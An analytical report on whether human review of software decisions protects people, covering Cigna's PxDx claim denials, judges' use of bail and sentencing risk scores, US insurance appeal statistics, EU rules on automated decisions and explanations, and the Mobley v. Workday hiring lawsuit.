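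Under a 2023 federal rule, Medicare Advantage plans can't decide that care is unnecessary by using software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must also review any decision that care is unnecessary. This rule is stricter than one that requires only a clinician's signature, because it also limits what the decision can be based on.

These protections have gaps. Most workers with insurance through their jobs are in plans whose employers pay the claims themselves, and a federal law called ERISA exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the government hasn't explained what that means when software is involved. The state laws mostly cover medical judgments, so an insurer may be able to use software to deny a claim on administrative grounds. The requirements that KFF lists don't include a minimum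 time per case or a count of how often reviewers disagree with the software.

### PxDx: 1.2 seconds per claim

California already required a competent clinician to make these decisions before it passed SB 1120. At the time, Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, was using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". PxDx lists tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one necessary. When a doctor bills for a test, software compares the billing code with the diagnosis code. Cigna pays if they match. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who signs the refusal.

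ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, examined internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told them.

At that speed, doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 refusals. ProPublica later reported that Cigna's dashboards from the same period listed four minutes for a prior authorization request. Spending four minutes on each PxDx claim would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of roughly 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

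The system saved Cigna money because it was fast. Former executives said that having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a doctor had needed to read each file, the reviews would probably have cost more than they saved. Requiring real review therefore protects patients partly by making small refusals unprofitable, and patients lose that protection when a doctor can sign a refusal in one second.

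Cigna replies that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment. The company says it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks this way, that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and that most patients owe nothing extra after a refusal. It also says the process is simple code-matching with no algorithms or AI, and Cigna (2025) repeated in court that PxDx isn't an "algorithm".

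Much of Cigna's response is a fair defence of automatic payment, but it does little to support the claim that doctors review the refusals. If Cigna refused 6 percent of the claims it checked, the reporters' count of 300,000 refusals would come from about five million claims, so that count is consistent with the 94 percent figure. If a doctor signed a refusal without reading it, the effect on the patient is the same whatever the software is called.

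One such patient was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. A reviewer from outside Cigna then decided in his favour. In this one case, the second Cigna doctor's review did not protect the patient, even though the doctor had evidently consulted his records.

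Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of decisions by a medical director, because its medical directors use the system and issue the refusals. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that a plan requiring a medical director's decision doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

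This is a useful precedent, but at that stage the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. Nobody has yet proved in court how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. According to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), two of the three types of claim survived, one for breach of Cigna's duties to plan members and one under California's unfair competition law. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026. The trial is set for November 30, 2027, and a second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

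### Why a conscientious reviewer still agrees

Review can also fail when the reviewer has the file and wants to get the answer right. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Suppose software is right in 97 of every 100 cases. A reviewer who checks every file will usually confirm the software's answer dozens of times before she finds a mistake, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of effort. More accurate software makes fewer errors, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to catch.

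A reviewer also needs time. According to ProPublica, a witness in a case involving the insurer Aetna testified that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. That allows about 12 minutes per case for someone who works 2,000 hours and does nothing else. Twelve minutes may be enough for a routine scan, but not to read the records of a patient who has spent weeks in hospital.

The information a reviewer sees first can also determine the decision. Debby Day reviewed cases for Cigna for more than 15 years, usually after a nurse had flagged them for refusal. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), she describes files from nurses that named the wrong patient, body part or disease. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient when it was her newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day caught the mistake, which would almost certainly have led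 to a refusal. People made these errors, but a software summary can mislead reviewers in the same way, as critics of the Home Office's asylum tool fear.

Day says working carefully counted against her. By her account, her bosses warned her in late 2020 that she might lose her job unless she worked faster, and she retired in 2022 after they put her on a performance plan. Cigna's dashboards gave each task a "handle time", which the company called an average and Day understood as a maximum. According to Newser, Cigna calls her a "disgruntled" former employee and denies that its policies encourage refusals.

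Even on Cigna's account, a doctor who checks more carefully than her colleagues will be slower than average. She can agree with a recommended refusal in moments, but to disagree she has to find the guideline and read the record. An insurer that measures doctors' speed therefore discourages them from disagreeing, whether or not it intends to.

### What judges do with a risk score

Judges are better placed than Cigna's doctors to disagree with an algorithm, because no insurance manager sets their pace. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, which they often override.

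In 2003 Virginia gave judges a tool for identifying low-risk offenders who could receive an alternative to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges rejected 57 percent of the tool's recommendations for an alternative and 27 percent of its recommendations against one. The tool did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety. Simulations suggest that if judges had always followed it, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

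Some of these overrides may have been deliberate policy. Judges were more lenient than the tool recommended towards defendants of certain ages, occupations or marital statuses, perhaps because they cared about things other than risk. But Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which is much harder to defend.

The economist Alex Albright found that when a tool recommended lenient bail, the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score widened. Judges differed in how closely they followed these recommendations. A recommendation changes a judge's incentives as well as her information, because if she releases someone on the tool's advice and that person commits a crime, she can point to the advice.

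Such a gap can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants all receive lenient recommendations, which one judge follows 90 percent of the time and another follows 50 percent of the time. If 80 of the white defendants appear before the first judge and 80 of the Black defendants appear before the second, with the rest appearing before the other judge, 82 white defendants and 58 Black defendants get lenient bail.

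The most rigorous evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases in the trial. In each case, the judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signed promise to return. The researchers calculated a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment in every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

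| | Judge not shown the recommendation | Judge shown the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool favoured release, judge required cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Tool favoured cash bail, judge released without it | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| All cases in which the judge required cash bail | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with the tool from about 70 to 75 percent, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. If a court reported only the 75 percent figure, readers couldn't tell how much the tool influenced its decisions.

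The recommendations didn't measurably improve the judge's accuracy in judging who would miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Following the tool automatically would have led to more needless cash bail. Having a judge decide therefore protected some defendants, but the judge protected them about as well without the tool. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the tool reduced needless harshness towards women and made the judge stricter with men the tool rated as risky.

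Other studies are a little more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Wisconsin result deserves more weight.

### Too few overrides, or the wrong ones

Cigna's doctors seem to have overridden almost nothing, while Virginia's judges overrode more than half of the recommendations for leniency. Both patterns can leave people worse off, because the number of overrides matters less than whether reviewers override the right cases.

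For a yes-or-no decision, an override improves accuracy only if the software was wrong in that case. Suppose the software is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrides 20. If she picks them at random, she corrects 4 errors and creates 16 new ones, so accuracy falls to 68 percent. If 12 of her 20 overrides correct errors, she creates only 8 new ones and accuracy rises to 84 percent. To improve accuracy, more than half of her overrides must correct errors, although the software is wrong in only a fifth of cases.

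Human review often doesn't improve an AI's decisions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was the better of the two. When people were better, the combination tended to beat both, presumably because those people could also tell when the AI was wrong.

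That finding is evidence against human review mainly where software is already more accurate than the reviewer and has a suitable goal. An average is also a poor guide to the case of a patient with an unusual condition, for whom the reviewer may be the only safeguard.

Reviewers also differ in skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues. Some of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

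Which way reviewers err seems to depend partly on the consequences they face for disagreeing with a recommendation. A Cigna doctor who investigates a recommended refusal falls behind her colleagues, and ICE officers, who answer to their managers, almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison will rarely learn that it was unnecessary. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), which draws on observation of pretrial officers at work, likewise traces their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. But fear of blame can't explain everything, since the judge in Dane County mostly departed from the tool to be more lenient.

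### Green's objection: review can excuse a bad system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. The policies still make lawmakers feel safe allowing software they would otherwise have rejected. When the software harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

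Green's experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen support the premise. People who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who didn't, but still did worse than the score alone. Participants couldn't judge how accurate the score was, and they didn't rely on it more when it performed better. They were members of the public rather than trained officials, so the experiments are weaker evidence about how officials would perform.

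Cigna's PxDx fits Green's argument well, though Green was writing about governments and Cigna is a company. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that the team thought the plan might be in a legal grey zone, and that the company's lawyers approved it. The lawyers would have had much more trouble approving it without a doctor's signature on each refusal.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

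Defenders of human review can argue that its failures have identifiable causes. Review is more likely to work if the reviewer is independent of whoever gains from the decision, has time to read the file, forms a view before seeing the software's answer, and works for an organisation that checks whether overrides were right. As far as the records show, PxDx met none of these conditions. The Dane County judge met the first condition and rejected nearly half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail.

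This reply seems right, but its conditions take time to meet. If Home Office caseworkers had to read the whole transcript and reach a provisional view before opening the summary, they would lose most of the 23 minutes the tool saves. Forming a view first can also make people reluctant to change it. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases when they saw an algorithm's advice. Such reluctance would protect a patient from a careless refusal, but it would also waste the advice where the software is more accurate.

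Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the defenders' conditions. A legislature could accept human review as a safeguard only if the deployer shows that the review meets those conditions and catches errors.

### What a deployer would have to publish

A deployer could collect some of the evidence at almost no cost, because its software can record how long reviewers spend on each case and whether they open the underlying file. An insurer could publish the median time per refusal and the share of refusals in which a doctor opened the patient's record. ProPublica's reporting suggests that for PxDx the median would be about a second and the share close to zero.

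The deployer should also publish how often reviewers override the software, with separate figures for favourable and unfavourable recommendations and for different groups of people. An overall rate could hide a reviewer who often overrides approvals and never overrides refusals. The deployer should disclose what reviewers see before they decide, and whether speed or agreement with the software affects their pay or their jobs.

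None of these figures would prove that reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers overturn 2 percent of recommended refusals, the software may be right 98 percent of the time, or the reviewers may be missing most of its errors. The deployer can find out by planting errors. It could take 200 requests that independent doctors agree it should approve, mark them for refusal, mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work, and withdraw them before any letters go out. Patients have good reason to trust the review if reviewers approve 180 of the 200, but little protection if they approve only 20.

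A deployer could also copy the Wisconsin trial by withholding the software's recommendation in a random sample of cases to measure how much it influences reviewers. Someone outside the organisation would need to choose the planted errors and check the results, because a deployer that wanted a good score could plant obvious errors.

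## Can people find out, appeal and win?

If a reviewer misses a mistake, often only the affected person is left to catch it. To put it right, she has to learn that software was involved, get the reasons for the decision, find the error, appeal before the deadline, reach someone independent of the deployer, and recover what she lost.

Even if no single step is very hard, most people may not get through all of them. If 70% of the people who reached each of the six steps got through it, only about 12% would complete all six (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

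| Step | Medicare Advantage patients | US job applicants | Asylum applicants in Britain | Louisiana prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that software was involved | Insurers often don't say | Employers often don't say | The Home Office doesn't say | The prison tells them their risk rating |
| Get reasons | A written notice | No general right | A refusal letter | The rating is the reason |
| Find the error | A doctor can compare the record with the coverage rules | Little to examine without suing | They can check the interview transcript but not the AI summary | They can check facts about their past, but good conduct in prison doesn't count |
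| Appeal in time | 65 days | No appeal, but 180 or 300 days to file a discrimination charge | Usually 14 days | No appeal against the score |
| Reach someone independent | Automatic if the insurer upholds its refusal | A federal agency or a court | A tribunal judge | A court, on whether the law is valid |
| Be made whole | Care, after a delay | Usually money, if anything | Protection, after a delay | A hearing, which may not end in parole |

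A patient can appeal without knowing about the software, because she has received a refusal and her doctor disagrees with it. But if she learned that a prediction based on other patients had influenced the date her coverage ended, she could explain in her appeal how she differs from them.

Job applicants mostly get stuck at finding out, since a rejection from software looks just like one from a recruiter. Even those who win may get a small payment rather than a job. iTutorGroup's $365,000 settlement comes to less than $1,825 for each of the more than 200 people its software turned away. Delay can also make a win worthless, as it did for Omega Young, who won back her benefits the day after she died.

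### What happens to 1,000 refusals

Medicare Advantage has unusually good records because plans must report their refusals and appeals to the government. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers approved 48.7 million prior authorization requests in full in 2024 and refused 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent, wholly or in part. In a partial refusal, an insurer might pay for only 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

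Out of every 1,000 refusals, 115 led to an appeal. Insurers reversed 93 of those (about 81 percent) and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885, so about 91 percent of all refusals stood. Nationally, that is roughly 380,000 reversals and 3.7 million refusals that stood.

Like the 90 percent figure in the nH Predict lawsuit, the 80.7 percent covers only the refusals that people appealed, so it can't be applied to all 4.1 million. A little algebra shows how wide the range of possible answers is. Let *w* be the share of all refusals that would fall if someone appealed them, *a* the share of those winnable refusals that people do appeal, and *b* the share of unwinnable ones that people appeal. The records give two equations:

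*w* × *a* = 0.093

(1 − *w*) × *b* = 0.022

With three unknowns and two equations, very different answers fit equally well.

| Refusals that would fall on appeal (*w*) | Winnable refusals appealed (*a*) | Unwinnable refusals appealed (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 31% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 19% | 4.4% |
| 81% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Neither the top row nor the bottom row of the table is very believable. In the top row, nearly everyone with a good case appeals, including people who are seriously ill. In the bottom row, doctors and patients can't tell a good case from a hopeless one.

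KFF's figures contain two hints that the truth is some way below the top row. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, but insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of the appealed refusals every year. If only the earlier appellants had good cases, the extra appeals should have lowered that rate. Comparing insurers also gives no sign that appeals are stronger where fewer people appeal. Kaiser's members appealed the smallest share of refusals, 1.6 percent, and also won least often, 51 percent of the time. But the kinds of care that insurers refuse may have changed since 2019, and Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals. A random audit like the one suggested for WISeR would give a much better answer.

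KFF points out that some denials may have been reversed only because the appeal supplied required documents that the first request lacked, but the patient's care came late either way.

Refusal rates can also mislead, because some insurers receive more requests per member than others. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance only 4.2 percent, but each refused about 13 requests for every 100 members, because Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one. Centene received 2.9 requests per member and refused 12.3 percent of them, or about 36 for every 100 members. It also reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals that people appealed. Unless most of those requests had been missing paperwork, whether Centene's members got care after a refusal depended largely on whether they or their doctors appealed.

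### Comparing insurance markets in 2025

A federal rule now requires more kinds of insurer to publish their prior authorization results. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the first year's figures from the websites of 14 large insurers. These insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43 percent in plans sold to individuals on the federal marketplace.

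The drop in the Medicare Advantage reversal rate from 80.7 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025 doesn't mean that appeals became harder to win. The 2024 figure covers the whole market, while the 2025 figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. For 2025, KFF also had to weight the insurers' rates by membership, because insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received. This can change the result a great deal. For example, if two insurers have equal membership, and one reverses its denials in 9,000 of 10,000 appeals while the other does so in 400 of 1,000, their combined reversal rate is 85 percent, but the average weighted by membership is 65 percent.

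Comparing the three markets with each other is no safer, because their members differ in age and health and ask for different treatments, and insurers don't have to break down their figures by type of care. An insurer that reports reversing 0 percent of appeals may have rejected every one or received none.

A difference in the rules may help explain Medicare Advantage's higher rate. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no automatic outside medical review. KFF reports that the health department's inspector general has suggested the automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage plans to consider the first appeal more carefully. This is plausible, since a plan has little to gain from defending a weak refusal that an outsider will then examine. Nick van Terheyden won his dispute with Cigna only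 when it reached an outside reviewer.

But automatic review can't fully explain high reversal rates. UnitedHealth reversed 81 percent of appealed refusals in its Medicaid plans, which don't have automatic review, while the other Medicaid insurers with usable figures reversed between 22 and 48 percent. Automatic review also happens only after a first appeal, so it doesn't help the 885 in 1,000 people who never appeal.

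Nobody publishes prior authorization figures for the employer-funded plans that cover most workers with job-based insurance, so those workers can't find out how often appeals succeed.

### Europe's right to object to automated decisions

American rules mostly give people a way to challenge a refusal, whether a person or software made it. European law also restricts the use of software to make the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal consequences or affects them about as seriously. A company or agency can still automate the decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give her side and to contest the result.

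The word "solely" seemed to make it easy to avoid the rule by having an employee sign the decision. The SCHUFA case, about credit scores that banks relied on, dealt with a version of this problem. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

The EU's highest court closed this gap in December 2023 by treating the score as the decision. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), says the GDPR prohibits such scoring in principle if clients such as banks give the score "a determining role". The court left it to a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), Hamburg's data protection authority called the ruling groundbreaking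 for decisions based on AI.

The same reasoning would probably apply to an employer whose recruiters look only at the ten applicants that software ranks highest. It would be harder to apply to a Home Office-style summary, which contains no score for a caseworker to follow.

### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people can demand after software makes a decision about them. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her score was good, according to the consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), but Dun & Bradstreet didn't give her enough information to find out why she had been refused.

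According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested that the company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't make a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation.

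Suppose a company requires 60 points for a phone contract and a woman scores 52. The company tells her that two more years at her current address would have earned her the missing 8 points. If it has recorded the wrong moving date, she can spot the mistake and send proof. This explanation is much more useful to her than a page of code or a letter about her "insufficient credit standing".

But the company might also have taken off 10 points for her postcode. It could truthfully tell her about the 8 points and not mention the 10, and she would never learn that living two streets away would have got her the contract. When a company chooses which example to give as an explanation, it can help people find errors in their data while hiding an objectionable rule. The court's requirement that people understand which data the company used should prevent this, if someone enforces it.

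### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many used in hiring, migration, law enforcement and access to essential services. Under the current text, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer what role the AI played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

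The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, argued in a commentary that it may therefore add little in practice to the GDPR. It could still matter when a human really does make the decision with help from AI. Such decisions may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, even after SCHUFA, but Article 86 requires only that the deployer decide "on the basis of" the system's output.

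People can't use the Article 86 right for the kinds of system discussed here until December 2, 2027. The AI Act as a whole began to apply on August 2, 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that define which systems those are. While the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission explained in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

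Some people will wait longer because the amending law covers high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. But a private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 and doesn't change its design might never owe applicants an explanation under the Act, which gives employers a reason to keep old software.

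BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should give people enough information to recognise that a deployer has broken the law and to complain to a regulator. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, also wants deployers to offer explanations without being asked, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain. Offering explanations without being asked would probably help most, because people who don't know that AI was involved won't think to ask.

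### Pressure to loosen the rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now fully automate important decisions on most legal grounds, not just under three narrow exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health, ethnicity or religion. The change therefore probably matters more to job applicants than to asylum seekers, whose claims nearly always involve such information. Applicants may also now have to ask for human involvement that the old rule would often have required from the start.

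The EU has considered a similar change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), would have shifted Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the final wording isn't settled.

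### When software writes the appeal

Patients and clinics increasingly use language models to draft appeals. A model can turn a refusal notice and a medical record into a letter in minutes, and check the patient's condition against the insurer's coverage rules. This makes it easier to find the error and meet the deadline, two steps at which ill people often give up.

Mello and colleagues found little hard evidence that AI tools work for either side in insurance disputes. A high success rate among a tool's customers wouldn't prove that it helps patients, because about 80 percent of all people who appealed Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 won. A proper test would offer the tool to a random half of patients who had just received a refusal, then compare how many in each half got the treatment, including those who never appealed.

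The Medicare figures suggest that such a tool could help most by getting more people to appeal, rather than by improving the letters of those who already do. Of every 1,000 refusals, people appeal 115 and win 93. If better letters raised the success rate to 90 percent, about 10 more patients would win. If making letters easier to write doubled the number of appeals, about 58 more would win, even with only half of the additional appeals succeeding.

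More appeals might also make insurers more careful about refusing. Suppose each refusal saves an insurer $200, and having a doctor read an appeal costs it $150. If the appeal succeeds, the insurer also loses the $200 saving. The table shows how much it keeps from an average refusal.

| | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Cost of reading each appeal | Insurer's average gain per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
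| Few people appeal | 10% | 80% | $150 | $169 |
| Software helps many people appeal | 50% | 80% | $150 | $45 |
| The insurer automates its replies and rejects more | 50% | 40% | $1 | about $160 |

The insurer has a strong reason to stop making doubtful refusals in the second row, but almost none in the third, because its own software lets it reject appeals at little expense. Patients are then hardly better off than before, although both sides send far more letters. This is the danger in what Mello and colleagues call an arms race.

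Medicare Advantage has some protection against what the third row describes. When a plan reconsiders a refusal it made on medical grounds, a doctor who wasn't involved in the first decision has to do it, and an independent reviewer sees any refusal the plan upholds. These rules would matter more as appeals multiplied, but plans would also be more tempted to let the doctor sign without reading, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did with refusals.

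Patients without access to an AI tool for writing appeals could be worse off if insurers came to treat a missing or clumsy appeal as a sign of a weak case. A doctor still needs to check the letters these tools write, because models can invent a study or misstate a diagnosis, which gives the insurer a fair reason to reject the letter.

The tools also help only people who have somewhere to send an appeal letter. A Louisiana prisoner can't appeal against his score, and an American job applicant who suspects that software rejected her can usually write only to the employer that used it.

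## Who answers when hiring software rejects people?

Unlike an insurer, which saves money when it wrongly refuses care, an employer gains nothing by wrongly rejecting a good applicant, but it loses very little. Suppose 400 people apply for one job and 20 of them would do it well. If software wrongly rejects half of those 20, the employer still has ten good candidates and will probably fill the job without noticing the mistake. It will notice a bad hire, so the software's vendor will hear about bad hires but very little about the ten good applicants who were rejected.

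More than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys mentioned in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. Few applicants have sued, and experts think one reason is that many don't know when an employer has used the software. Applying elsewhere may not help a rejected applicant much if the next employer uses the same software.

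### When many employers use the same screen

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 30 percent of them. The table compares ten programs that make unrelated mistakes with ten copies of one program.

| | Ten independent screens | Ten identical screens |
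|---|---|---|
| Applications that pass, out of 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| People who pass all ten | about 28 | 700 |
| People who fail all ten | almost certainly none | 300 |

Each employer's accuracy is the same in both columns, so no employer could identify the 300 people from its own records. The chance of failing all ten screens is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰) if the screens are independent and 30 percent if they are identical.

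The result depends heavily on how many employers share the screen. If nine of the ten employers use the same one and the tenth screens independently, about 90 people fail everywhere. If only four share it, fewer than one person in 1,000 does. Human recruiters aren't fully independent either. If they all distrust gaps in work history, the same people are rejected everywhere, even without software.

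Sharing software can also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two employers hiring from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, whichever hires second gets that ranking's second choice, but if each makes its own, the second employer usually gets its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing software can leave the two with worse hires overall, even if the software is more accurate than either employer's recruiters. Each may still do better by using the software, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to give it up.

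*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, examines whether different models fail the same people. The researchers compared the number of people every model got wrong with the number expected if the models' errors were unrelated. Training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people. Adapting one large model to different tasks had mixed effects. The researchers used standard research datasets rather than employers' records, so the size of the effect in hiring is still unknown.

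### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

The vendor is the only party that could see a pattern across many employers. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main attempt to hold a vendor responsible for such a pattern. According to HR Dive (2026), Derek Mobley says companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, and the court thought this supported his claim that software had made the decision, according to HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination*. He complained to the EEOC in 2021 and sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

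US job-discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday says it is just a software company. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him try again. The EEOC then filed a brief on his side. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers, describes how the agency compared hiring software to tax software. Under US tax rules, a program counts as a tax preparer if it gives more than "mere mechanical assistance". The EEOC argued that hiring software can also go beyond such assistance.

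In July 2024, Judge Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). An employer that requires a nursing licence has made that decision itself, even if software checks for the licence. But if the software ranks 400 nurses by a method the employer can't see, it is harder to say that the employer alone has chosen among them.

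Judge Lin illustrated the problem with an invented vendor that deliberately screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling its customers. The employers wouldn't have intended to discriminate, and without the agent theory nobody could hold the vendor liable. Applicants might still sue the employers for disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. But they would have to find out which employers used the software and then sue them one at a time.

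The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, so the case now turns largely on disparate impact.

### From one applicant to 15,000

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action over alleged age discrimination, which lets applicants aged 40 and over join the case. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, notes that the standard at this stage is lenient and that judges examine the evidence more closely later. Workday objected that employers used its features in different ways and that applicants had different qualifications. Judge Lin replied that the applicants shared one central question, whether the system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage.

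Workday also objected to the size of the group. It had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The judge answered, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

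Workday then argued that the federal ban on age discrimination lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken Workday's view, so whether applicants can bring such claims may depend on where they sue.

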